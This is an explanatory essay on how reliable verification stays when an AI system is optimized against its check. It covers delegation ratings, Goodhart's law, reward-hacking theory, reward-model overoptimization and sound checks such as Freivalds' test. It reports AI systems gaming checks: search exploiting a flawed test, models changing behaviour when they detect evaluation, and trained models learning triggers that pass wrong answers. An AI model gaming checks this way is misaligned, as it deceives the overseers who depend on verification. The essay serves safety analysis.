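# Whether a Decision Stays Checkable When the Decider Can Optimize Against the Check

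## What a checkability rating measures

A checkability rating measures how reliably and easily someone can catch a wrong decision of a given type. Firms and researchers use these ratings to decide which work an AI system may do on its own, which work a person should review first, and which work should stay with people. Mathematical proofs and computer code tend to score high because a machine can check them in seconds, while open-ended research scores low.

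Merging a change to a program is a typical decision with a high checkability rating. An AI system writes the change, all the team's tests pass, and someone must decide whether to merge it. *HAIF* (Marc Bara, 2026), a proposed set of working rules for teams of people and AI systems, describes such a case in an invented six-person software team. The team has rated the task "high" for verifiability. On the third day, the AI system produces an API endpoint, a piece of code through which other programs reach the product. The endpoint handles authentication correctly, looks professional and passes the tests, but it applies a business rule that contradicts the specification. A human reviewer notices the contradiction before delivery.

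In that story, the system made a mistake that no test covered. Nobody was trying to get a bad endpoint past the tests. Suppose instead that developers had trained the system by rewarding it whenever tests passed, and that it was capable enough to find what the tests leave out. Would the rating "high" still be accurate?

A *check* (or verifier) is any procedure that accepts or rejects a decision, such as a test suite, an answer key, a proof checker, a rubric, or a judge. *Ground truth* is whether the decision is right, which the check only estimates. A *false accept* is a wrong decision that passes the check, like the endpoint, and a *false reject* is a right decision that fails it. Many papers call these false positives and false negatives. The endpoint passed because of a *specification gap*, the difference between what a check tests and what its owner wants.

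### Cost, delay and accuracy

A single checkability score can combine several quantities without showing them separately: the time, money and expertise a check requires, the delay before anyone learns the truth, and the check's accuracy. Accuracy is how often the verdict matches the truth, and it splits into a false-accept rate and a false-reject rate.

These can vary independently, as several everyday examples in AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) show. A finished sudoku takes moments to check. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, though the checker can start immediately. A new diet can be proposed in one sentence but takes years to test. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, or test cases with ample coverage, anyone can grade a solution quickly. How often that grade is wrong depends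 on the key and the coverage, and can't be inferred from the speed of grading.

Cost is also by far the easiest of these to measure, because anyone who runs a check once knows roughly what it costs. Measuring the check's false-accept rate requires decisions that have been shown to be wrong by some other means, and few of these are available when it takes a long time to find out whether a decision was right. It is therefore unsurprising that the proposed ratings rely heavily on cost.

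### How people make the ratings and what they do with them

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) lists verifiability among eleven characteristics of a task and defines it as the relative difficulty and cost of validating the outcome. High verifiability permits what the paper calls "trustless" delegation, in which the person handing over a task needs no particular trust in whoever takes it. Low verifiability calls for a trusted party or expensive supervision. The paper also bases a rule on this rating, called "contract-first decomposition", under which the delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting it until the pieces fit the available checks, such as formal proofs or unit tests.

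The word "trustless" covers both proofs and unit tests, which is odd because a proof checker goes through every step of an argument, while a test suite tries a program on a limited number of inputs. Some checks are sound, meaning that the probability of accepting a wrong answer is capped no matter who chose the answer. An ordinary test suite has no such cap, yet Tomašev and colleagues count code as automatically verifiable when test cases exist for it.

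They recognize that a party might work against the check. They discuss *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the check without achieving the intended goal, and they list "verification subversion", the manipulation of an AI judge through planted instructions, among the threats from malicious parties. But their definition of verifiability doesn't account for who does the task or what that party gains by passing. The framework is conceptual and includes no test of a check against a decider trying to pass it.

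Bara's framework is closer to a procedure. The team grades each task on how well defined it is, how feasible it is to verify, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI system has done on that type of task so far. A matrix converts the grades into one of four tiers of autonomy. The endpoint was in the second tier, where a person reviews everything before delivery, and that is why somebody caught the error. If the system's record had been "mature" rather than "established", the same task would have been in the third tier, where people review a sample of the output. The suggested starting rate is 20 percent, so four in five bad endpoints would have gone through only the automated checks.

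Promotion to that third tier requires at least five work cycles with an error rate below a threshold and no critical errors. A team can count only the errors it has found, so a system whose wrong answers all go undetected would look ideal for promotion. Bara provides some protection by having teams record false acceptances and having experienced teams plant known errors to see how many their reviewers catch. But planted errors reflect a colleague's idea of a mistake, which may have little in common with what an optimizing system would submit. Bara leaves all empirical validation to future work, so there are no results for either kind of error.

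*The Distillation of Work* (2026), from the advisory firm Seampoint, has much broader coverage. It scores 18,898 tasks from 848 US jobs on consequence of error, verification cost, accountability requirements and physical reality. Verification cost here means whether someone can double-check the output without redoing the work. The report sorts the tasks into five categories from "Automated" to "Human-Only" and estimates that organizations can safely delegate work worth 15.7 percent of US wages today, about $1.6 trillion a year. Jeff Whatcott (2026), in *The Backstory Behind "The Distillation of Work"*, reports that 90 percent of the tasks the firm classed as immediately deployable have trivial verification costs, while 73 percent of the high-resistance tasks take about as much effort to check as to do, or more. This is less surprising than he says, because the worst of the four constraints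 decides a task's category, so a task with a high verification cost can hardly end up in the deployable group.

The rating depends very little on how accurate a check is. A panel of language models did the scoring, and Seampoint's published reliability figures (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88) measure how much the models agreed with one another. Four models can correctly agree that a test suite takes little effort to run even if the suite passes half of the bad code it receives. Seampoint reports no trial of any check, whether or not the decider was trying to game it.

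Whatcott's example of an easy case is a unit test that an AI system writes for an existing function. The developer runs the test and it passes or fails, so verification, he writes, is "instant and deterministic". He is right, but a pass shows only that the test ran without failing, and a test can do that without testing anything. Bara's imaginary team runs into this problem when a unit test that nobody had sampled turns out to contain an assertion that passes when it should fail.

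Wei rates tasks for a different purpose. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. He names five properties that matter: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely ("low noise"), and solutions can be ranked by quality, not just passed or failed. The list does include accuracy, but "noise" suggests random errors, and Wei offers no test of a check against a solver that searches for its errors.

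Verifier's law is awkward for the delegation schemes because the features that earn a task a high rating are largely the ones that let a developer repeatedly train a system against its check. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had language models score 17,951 US work tasks on how feasible it would be to build a training environment for each. Two of the eight scores are for verification method and for the timing and detail of feedback. Data entry keyers, payroll clerks and tax preparers rank near the top, and they do much the same work that Seampoint lists as safe to delegate now: payment processing, data extraction, document classification and routine calculations.

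The index shows where training against a check is feasible. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink did not try to measure how reliable any check would remain under that training. Still, the overlap suggests that the tasks people rate safest to hand over are often those where *optimization pressure* will be greatest. Optimization pressure is how hard a decider searches for whatever the check rewards, or how hard its developers train it to do so.

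### An accuracy figure describes the check and the source of errors together

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, write down the assumption that the rating schemes leave unstated. They model a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and then check the result. If the worker always delegates, the probability of a right outcome is

p = p_a + (1 − p_a) · φ(s) · p_w

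Here p_a is the AI system's success rate and p_w is the worker's own. The first term covers the cases the system gets right. The second covers the cases where the system is wrong but the worker notices the error and redoes the task correctly. The chance of noticing, φ(s), rises with the effort s the worker puts in, for instance as 1 − e^(−αs), where α is the worker's skill at checking.

With the illustrative values p_a = 0.65 and p_w = 0.75, a worker who notices 80 percent of errors ends up with the right outcome 86 percent of the time, and one who notices 40 percent does so 75.5 percent of the time. In the model, φ, the share of errors noticed, falls only if the worker puts in less effort or is less skilled. A system that had learned which errors this worker tends to overlook would also lower φ, even at the same effort and skill, but φ has no term for that.

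A check's false-accept rate depends on which errors the decider makes. Suppose a bug has 1,000 possible wrong fixes, and a test suite passes 50 of them. If a programmer submits wrong fixes at random, an evaluator would report a false-accept rate of 5 percent. If the programmer submits only wrong fixes from among the 50, the same suite passes every one. In symbols, the false-accept rate is the sum, over all wrong decisions w, of G(w) · a(w). The check determines a(w), the chance that it passes w, and the decider determines G(w), the share of its errors that take the form w.

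An *honest error* is a mistake that a decider makes while trying to be right, and the check doesn't influence it. An *optimized error* is a wrong decision that a decider produces or selects because it passes the check. Ratings are usually based on experience with honest errors, or on a guess about them. When errors are optimized instead, G shifts toward the wrong decisions with the highest a.

A check's false-accept rate depends on the system being checked, even when that system isn't trying to fool the check. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had the same models judge the solutions without seeing the correct answers. As the model writing the solutions got stronger, the judges rejected a substantially smaller share of the wrong ones, while their acceptance of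 right ones rose only slightly. Nobody had rewarded the models for convincing a judge. Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot, so a false-accept rate measured on an older system may be too low for a stronger new one.

Adding more checks does not necessarily help. If a check has an independent one-in-ten chance of missing each wrong answer on every run, three runs let through one wrong answer in a thousand. If it instead always misses the same tenth of wrong answers and catches the rest, any number of runs will let through one in ten. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) builds a theory of stacked checks on this difference. It concludes that evaluators must measure the miss rate on the generator's own errors, because synthetic or third-party errors may not expose the blind spots that the generator and the check share. That counts against relying on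 planted errors of the sort Bara recommends.

Theorists sometimes state this restriction explicitly. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how verification makes unreliable systems reliable, notes that its main theorem assumes the verifier does not shape the errors. Once a generator optimizes for acceptance, the check's ability to separate right from wrong "can silently collapse". This is a case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops tracking its target once someone optimizes it directly.

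An *exploitable false accept* is a wrong answer that passes a check because of a trigger the decider can find and reproduce. When the decider can optimize against the check, these are more dangerous than false accepts caused by random glitches, which the decider gains little by trying to repeat.

### How a decider comes to optimize against the check

The simplest way to optimize against a check is to choose among many attempts. A system proposes many candidates, the check scores them, and the system keeps the best scorer. This requires no learning. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to propose and refine programs, works roughly this way, and Wei praises it for "ruthless optimization". *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to a large collection of mathematical problems, also reports a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems required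 a condition such as positivity to hold everywhere, but the check tested only a discrete approximation of it, and the search found candidates that exploited the difference. Each candidate may have been only a guess, with the optimization happening in the choice among them.

A decider can also be trained on the check's verdict. For language models, the standard form of this training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes answers to a set of problems, an automatic check grades each one, and the training algorithm makes the answers that passed more likely in future. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. It adapted the existing method of training on human feedback by replacing the model that predicts what people prefer with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward if the answer verifies and zero otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)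 lists checks that include proof checkers and symbolic algebra for mathematics, unit tests for code, database lookups for facts, and the final result for games. Training raises the average verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The guide names one remaining failure mode, solutions that pass verification without being correct. This is the optimized error, and training can produce it by teaching the model to repeat a false accept that first occurred by chance. That is one reason *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such training, finds that a check's accuracy before training is not a sufficient guide.

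A decider can also knowingly tailor its decisions to the check. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour to the evaluation. People do the same when they study for the exam instead of the subject. This need not involve deceit. A programmer whose manager has defined "done" as "all tests pass" may openly write code just to pass the tests, and may believe the manager wants this.

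Selection and training can optimize a decider against a check without the decider knowing that the check exists. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) ran two very crude optimizers against flawed checks of the kind used in RLVR. One was a search over answer templates, and the other was a minimal trained policy, essentially a table of probabilities with no intentions, adjusted toward whatever earned reward. Both ended up with high reward and low correctness.

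## What the mathematics of selection predicts

Suppose a check passes every right answer and 2 percent of wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong still depends on who submitted it.

A decider who is right 80 percent of the time submits 1,000 answers. All 800 right answers pass, and so do 4 of the 200 wrong ones. About 0.5 percent of the accepted answers (4 in 804) are wrong.

Another decider is right 1 percent of the time but submits a new answer after every rejection until one passes. Per 1,000 attempts, the check passes 10 right answers and about 20 wrong ones, so about 66 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. This decider needs about 34 attempts, on average, to get an answer accepted.

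In general, if the decider is right with probability r and the check passes a share f of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right is

r / (r + (1 − r) · f)

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1/f, which is 50 here. Odds of 4 to 1 become 200 to 1, while odds of 1 to 99 become only 50 to 99.

Neither of these deciders has tried to fool the check. Suppose instead that someone has 100 different wrong answers, each with an independent 2 percent chance of passing. They all fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 87 percent. Thirty-five wrong answers are enough for better-than-even odds. The answers have to differ in ways that matter to the check. If they were rewordings that all passed or failed together, the chance would still be 2 percent.

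### Why more attempts stop helping

Resampling, or generating answers until one passes a check, is a popular way to get better results from a weak language model. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested it on two collections of short programming problems. They used the collections' original unit tests as the check and a much larger set of hidden tests as a proxy for correctness. Like the check in the example, the original tests had no false rejects.

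The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the hidden tests. For many models, this share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. The 2 percent check has the same kind of ceiling. A decider that is right on 1 percent of its attempts ends up with a right answer 34 percent of the time, however long it keeps trying. It would have to be right on at least 7.4 percent of its attempts to match the unchecked first attempts of the 80 percent decider.

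Stroebl and colleagues also found that a larger share of the accepted programs were wrong when they allowed more attempts. This happens because problems differ in difficulty, even though every attempt is a fresh draw. Suppose the decider is right 80 percent of the time on the easy half of the problems and 1 percent of the time on the hard half. After one attempt at each problem, 2.9 percent of accepted answers are wrong, because hardly any hard problems have an accepted answer yet. If the decider keeps trying until every problem has one, 33 percent are wrong.

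This makes it worthwhile to give up early. When Stroebl and colleagues awarded one point for a right program and deducted four for a false accept, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though they deducted nothing for extra attempts. When the penalty for false accepts was small, the best limit was much higher for some model families, and the researchers could not explain why. With the four-point penalty, the 1 percent decider in the example should not submit anything, because an accepted answer is worth having only if it is at least 80 percent likely to be right.

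*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), like Zhou and colleagues, finds that stronger generators' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured something different: the share of passing answers that are wrong. If 10 percent of the 80 percent decider's mistakes were plausible enough to pass, 2.4 percent of its accepted answers would be wrong, which is still far below 66 percent.

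When a check returns a score, its owner can raise the cutoff, which rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. The check's ROC curve plots this trade-off, with the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every cutoff. With unlimited attempts, a false reject only adds time, so the achievable accuracy depends on the ratio of the first share to the second at the strictest cutoffs. Dorner and colleagues (2025) analyzed resampling in these terms. As *Checking the Checkers* summarizes the theory, the curve near zero false accepts limits the accuracy that anyone can reach, and measurements made with little computation can't predict that limit. If the ratio never rises above 50, the 1 percent decider can't exceed 34 percent accuracy at any cutoff.

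### Picking the highest score

Often the owner of a check doesn't set a cutoff at all but keeps whichever candidate scores highest. In the simplest model of this, the score M is the true quality G plus an independent error X with an average of zero. Because the error is independent, the covariance of G and M is just Var(G), and the variance of M is Var(G) + Var(X). If both variables are normal, the best estimate of quality given the score is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of M:

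E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[M]) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

The fraction at the end is the share of an above-average score that is due to quality, on average, rather than error. If quality and error both have a variance of 1, the share is half. The top scorer among 100 candidates then scores about 3.5 above average, and its quality is about 1.8 above average. With a noisier check, whose error has a variance of 4, the share falls to a fifth. The top score rises to about 5.6 above average, while that candidate's quality falls to about 1.1 above average.

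Decision analysts call this disappointment the *optimizer's curse*. Even if every score is right on average, the winner's score tends to be too high, because a lucky error helps a candidate win. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. Its remedy is to "just use Bayes", which means discounting each score by the share of it that is likely to be noise. This can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. If quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a score of 4 with an error variance of 4 implies an expected quality of 0.8, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25 implies 2.4.

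### When the top scores are all error

With normal errors, choosing among more candidates always brings some real improvement, though less than the scores suggest. This can fail when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, if a glitch in a grader adds 1,000 points to one answer in 10,000, and real differences in quality are only a few points, then every answer that scores above 500 got there through the glitch. On average, these answers are no better than the others.

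Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the average quality of the answers that reach it falls back to the average quality of all answers. This happens because a very high score is most likely to come from a very large error and ordinary quality. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, they prove that average quality instead rises without limit. In a similar model, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that score and goal are even negatively correlated among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

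Developers commonly try to limit such damage by penalizing KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved a model's distribution of answers from where it started. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can't be relied on when the error has a heavy tail. A model that gives an answer worth t points with probability c/t gains about c points on average, however large t is. As t grows, the model gives this answer less often, and the penalty shrinks toward zero. The model can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average score while hardly changing and without getting any better.

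There is little sign that this describes the reward models tested, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores of two open-source models looked mostly light-tailed, and even a search for inputs with extreme scores found nothing that could be exploited in this way. A pass/fail check can't have this problem, because no error can be larger than the difference between a pass and a fail.

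The reassuring half of the theory assumes that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. In their example, quality is standard normal, and only answers with quality between −1 and 1 get any error, with a variance of 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but as the bar rises, nearly all the answers that clear it are mediocre ones with large positive errors. (They give the limit of average quality as 0. It is actually 1, but either way stricter selection doesn't keep raising it.) A decider that looks for the check's errors breaks independence in the same way, because it concentrates on wrong answers that the check overrates.

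### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

These results are special cases of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its connection to a goal. The table applies each to a check that passed 2 percent of wrong answers when its owner measured it.

| Kind | What goes wrong | What happens to the 2 percent check |
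|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error | The rate stays at 2 percent, but repeated attempts collect the lucky passes |
| Extremal | Selection reaches unusual cases, where score and goal no longer go together | Ordinary wrong answers pass 2 percent of the time, but very strange ones pass far more often |
| Causal | An action changes the score without changing the goal to match | A submitted program alters the test results |
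| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the measure | The decider works out which wrong answers pass and submits those |

Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, so they occur even if the decider has no intentions. The check's owner can correct for regressional effects by discounting the scores, if they know how large the errors are. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate, because the check may work well on every case its owner has seen. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

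A causal effect requires an intervention, but nobody has to intend any harm. In another of their examples, a regulator uses a model of wind speed to decide where to put windmills, and the windmills slow the wind. Similarly, a blind search over programs could find one that overwrites its own test results, and would keep it because it scored well.

Adversarial effects are the only ones that Manheim and Garrabrant define by an agent's goals. Their best-known example is the story, possibly a legend, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The owner of a check may find it hard to tell these effects from the others, because training alone can lead a model to the same wrong answers that a schemer would submit. But an agent that intends to beat a check can also plan ahead. If it understands the check, it can go straight to a false accept that blind search might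 never reach, and it can avoid using it while someone is measuring the error rate.

### The overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how real quality changes as optimization pressure increases. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgments, then optimized a language model's answers against these imitations. Some experiments kept the best-scoring of n answers, and others used reinforcement learning.

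At first, true quality rose along with the imitation's score. Then it peaked and fell while that score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, two formulas fit the true score R:

Best of n: R = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α measures the initial gain, and β measures how quickly it wears off. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at d = α/(2β) for best of n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best of n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows slowly, from about 1.9 at 100 candidates to 3.2 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000.

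Regressional effects alone can't produce this decline, because under the normal model above, real quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects, in which the optimized answers no longer resemble those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so real quality fell less when answers were optimized against them.

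A larger policy (the model doing the answering) did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between apparent and true score. If this held for stronger deciders, a rating could remain a usable check on them. But both policies were GPT-3-era models, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak for adversarial strategies. They warned that the curves might break down once models became capable of such strategies.

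*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement learning formula on methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula fit the results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Penalizing long answers, which these methods tend to favor, did not remove the decline. As in the earlier work, a model judged the quality of the answers, in this case GPT-4, so neither set of curves would reveal mistakes that people and both judges share.

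### What an unhackable check would require

The curves show what happened under particular optimizers. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a measure would be safe under any optimizer. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. They call a measure, or proxy, *hackable* if it ranks some policy above another that the true goal ranks higher. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and improving the proxy score can never make the true result worse.

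"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates this with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but rewards the robot only for the attic and bedroom. This proxy reward is unhackable because the robot can never gain reward by doing work the owner values less. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy becomes hackable, because the robot earns more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would value twice as much.

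The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't. Once a decider can also randomize, almost no proxy is unhackable. Suppose answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy ranks them correctly but scores them 2, 1.5 and 0. A decider who gives A 60 percent of the time and C otherwise averages a true value of 1.2, which is better than the 1 from always giving B. But its average proxy score is also 1.2, which is worse than B's 1.5. To rule out every such reversal, the proxy has to match the relative sizes of the differences between true values as well as their order.

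Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of available policies includes a continuous region, however small, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true goal does or treat them all as equal. This still holds when only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies are considered, because both sets contain such a region. But any finite set of policies has a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true goal, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently.

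A pass/fail check is hackable if it passes even one wrong answer that the decider can produce. A decider who always submits that answer passes 100 percent of the time and is never right. One who submits an accepted right answer half the time and a rejected wrong answer otherwise passes less often but is right more often. A similar argument applies to a check that rejects even one right answer. Only a perfect check is therefore unhackable, and a check that passes 2 in a billion wrong answers is as hackable as one that passes 2 percent.

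*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a good one should separate reasonable proxies from those that have nothing to do with the goal. Skalse and colleagues largely anticipated this criticism, acknowledging that their definition is arguably too strict because it counts reversals that no optimizer is likely to find. They also say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Still, their theorem shows that nobody can call an imperfect check safe against every optimizer without also limiting what the decider can do.

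One way to get a guarantee is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, the one that is optimal under the proxy and a reference policy. This guarantee is useful when these are the only two options, but it doesn't cover the intermediate policies that training produces.

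### When random errors only slow learning

So far, the mathematics has mostly been bad news for imperfect checks. There is a more optimistic result about RLVR, and it depends on *Youden's J*, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups:

J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

J is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for a check that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for a check that passes wrong answers more often than right ones. The 2 percent check has a J of 0.98.

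Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On average, a right answer earns J more reward than a wrong one. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ(p) the spread of rewards within a group, then in the simplest version of their model

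dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p² · (1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the probability of a wrong answer rises or falls. If J is above zero, that probability keeps falling toward zero, and errors in the check only slow the fall. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as it would with an error-free check.

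Researchers tested the prediction by training a small language model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping unit test verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| False-accept rate | False-reject rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
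| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning did change around zero, as predicted. The claim about the final outcome is less certain, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to show whether the noisy runs would catch up. Rad and colleagues also show that with a KL penalty, which they left out of the experiment, training settles at a point where some answers are still wrong, so more steps would not close the gap entirely.

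False accepts did more damage than false rejects at the same J. Rad and colleagues present this as support for their theory of learning rates, but the rates they cite describe the late stages of training and imply the opposite, that learning should eventually be faster without false rejects. Their equation does fit the result at the start of training. When 87 percent of answers are wrong, σ is about 0.19 with only false rejects and 0.44 with only false accepts, so the model should at first learn more than twice as fast with only false rejects.

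All of this assumes that an error depends only on whether the answer is right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors random and contrasts them with systematic errors, which depend on the question and the answer, for instance on whether the answer contains a certain word. The rate of random errors stays constant during training, but the rate of systematic errors can change because the model may learn to trigger or avoid them.

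Suppose the 2 percent check always passes the one wrong answer in 50 that contains a trigger and always fails the rest, so that no wrong answer passes by chance. An evaluator who measures this check before training will find a false-accept rate of 2 percent and a J of 0.98. But training always gives triggered wrong answers the same full reward as right ones. If it only scales up whatever passes, the decider that began with 1 percent right answers will end up giving triggered wrong answers 66 percent of the time, the same figure as for resampling. By then all its wrong answers pass, so J has fallen to zero and the decider can learn nothing more from the check.

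The outcome could be even worse under GRPO. Rad and colleagues show that when several approaches earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start crowds out the others. In this example, triggered wrong answers start out about twice as common as right ones. If the triggered wrong answers count as one approach and the right answers as another, the model will end up wrong every time. For the decider that starts out right 80 percent of the time, right answers outnumber triggered ones by 200 to 1, and the same process would eliminate the errors. The same check, with the same measured J, can therefore lead to opposite results depending on how the model behaves before training.

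This only extends the random-error model to one very simple trigger. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the field's largest gap is the lack of a theory for exploitable errors under this kind of training. Most of what researchers know about these errors comes from experiments in which they planted the triggers themselves.

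## Checks designed to hold whoever submits the answer

A false-accept rate is an average over the wrong answers a particular decider submits, so it can change when the decider does. *Soundness* limits each wrong answer's chance of passing. If no wrong answer has more than a 1 percent chance of passing, the false-accept rate can't exceed 1 percent, whichever wrong answers the decider submits.

A check can perform well on average without being sound. Suppose a decider multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B, and submits the product C. Recomputing all of C by the textbook method takes a billion multiplications, while recomputing one randomly chosen entry takes only 1,000. This spot check always catches a bug that makes every entry wrong, so an evaluator who tested it only on such bugs would report a false-accept rate of zero. But a C with a single wrong entry passes 999,999 times in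 a million.

### Freivalds' test

In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a better test:

1. The decider commits to C.
2. The checker flips a coin for each column to draw r, a list of 1,000 zeros and ones.
3. The checker multiplies B by r and then A by the result, which gives A(Br), and separately computes Cr.
4. If the two match, the checker accepts C.

This takes about 3 million multiplications. A right C always passes. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry d, in row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr is d · r_j plus a sum that depends on the other coin flips. Whatever those flips are, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes entry i by d, so at most one of the two values of r_j can make it zero. Any wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

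One run is a weak test, since a C with a single wrong entry passes it exactly half the time. But the probability that a wrong C passes k runs with new coin flips is at most 1/2^k. Twenty runs need 60 million multiplications, 6 percent of the work of recomputing the product, and bring that probability below one in a million. Once C is fixed, only the coin flips determine whether a run misses the error, so the runs can't share a blind spot, which is a common reason stacked checks fail.

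A decider can still raise its chance of success by submitting many wrong products. With a million, it could have up to a 61 percent chance of getting at least one through 20 runs of the check. Another 20 runs on each product would bring that chance below one in a million. Each extra run halves the maximum chance that a given wrong product passes, so the decider has to submit about twice as many to keep the same overall limit.

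The guarantee depends on the decider not knowing r when it chooses C. With two columns and r = (1, 0), Cr is the first column of C, so the second column can contain anything. A decider who knows r can always make changes to C that cancel out in Cr, and the wrong product then passes every time, even though the checker does the same arithmetic. With 1,000 columns, a decider who knows the r used in each of the 20 runs can make changes that cancel out in all of them.

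The checker therefore has to keep r secret until the decider has committed to C, and has to draw a new r for each check. If the checker reuses r, any wrong C that passed once will pass again, and training on the verdicts will reinforce it. A test suite with fixed inputs has the same weakness. Secrecy matters less when a check leaves nothing out. A sudoku checker can be public because it checks every row, column and box.

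### Program checkers and interactive proofs

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan extended this idea to a general method for checking a program's answer without trusting the program. Their *program checker* may run the untrusted program on other inputs and compare the results. It accepts with high probability if the program is right on every input, and rejects with high probability if the answer being checked is wrong, however the program behaves on other inputs. This guarantee assumes that the program is a fixed function, which always gives the same answer to the same question, so it doesn't cover a decider who remembers earlier questions and adapts to them.

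*Interactive proofs*, which theorists introduced a few years earlier, also cover that kind of decider. A checker with modest computing power questions a prover who has unlimited power and may lie. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks are different, meaning that no relabeling of the nodes turns one into the other. Trying every relabeling would take far too long. Instead, the checker picks one of the networks by coin flip, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. The checker again has to keep its random choices secret. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they don't, the shuffled network matches both and the prover can only guess, with less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

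In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take impractically long. This class is huge, but each problem in it needs an exact definition of a right answer, such as "C equals AB", so the result doesn't cover questions like whether a change does what the customer wanted.

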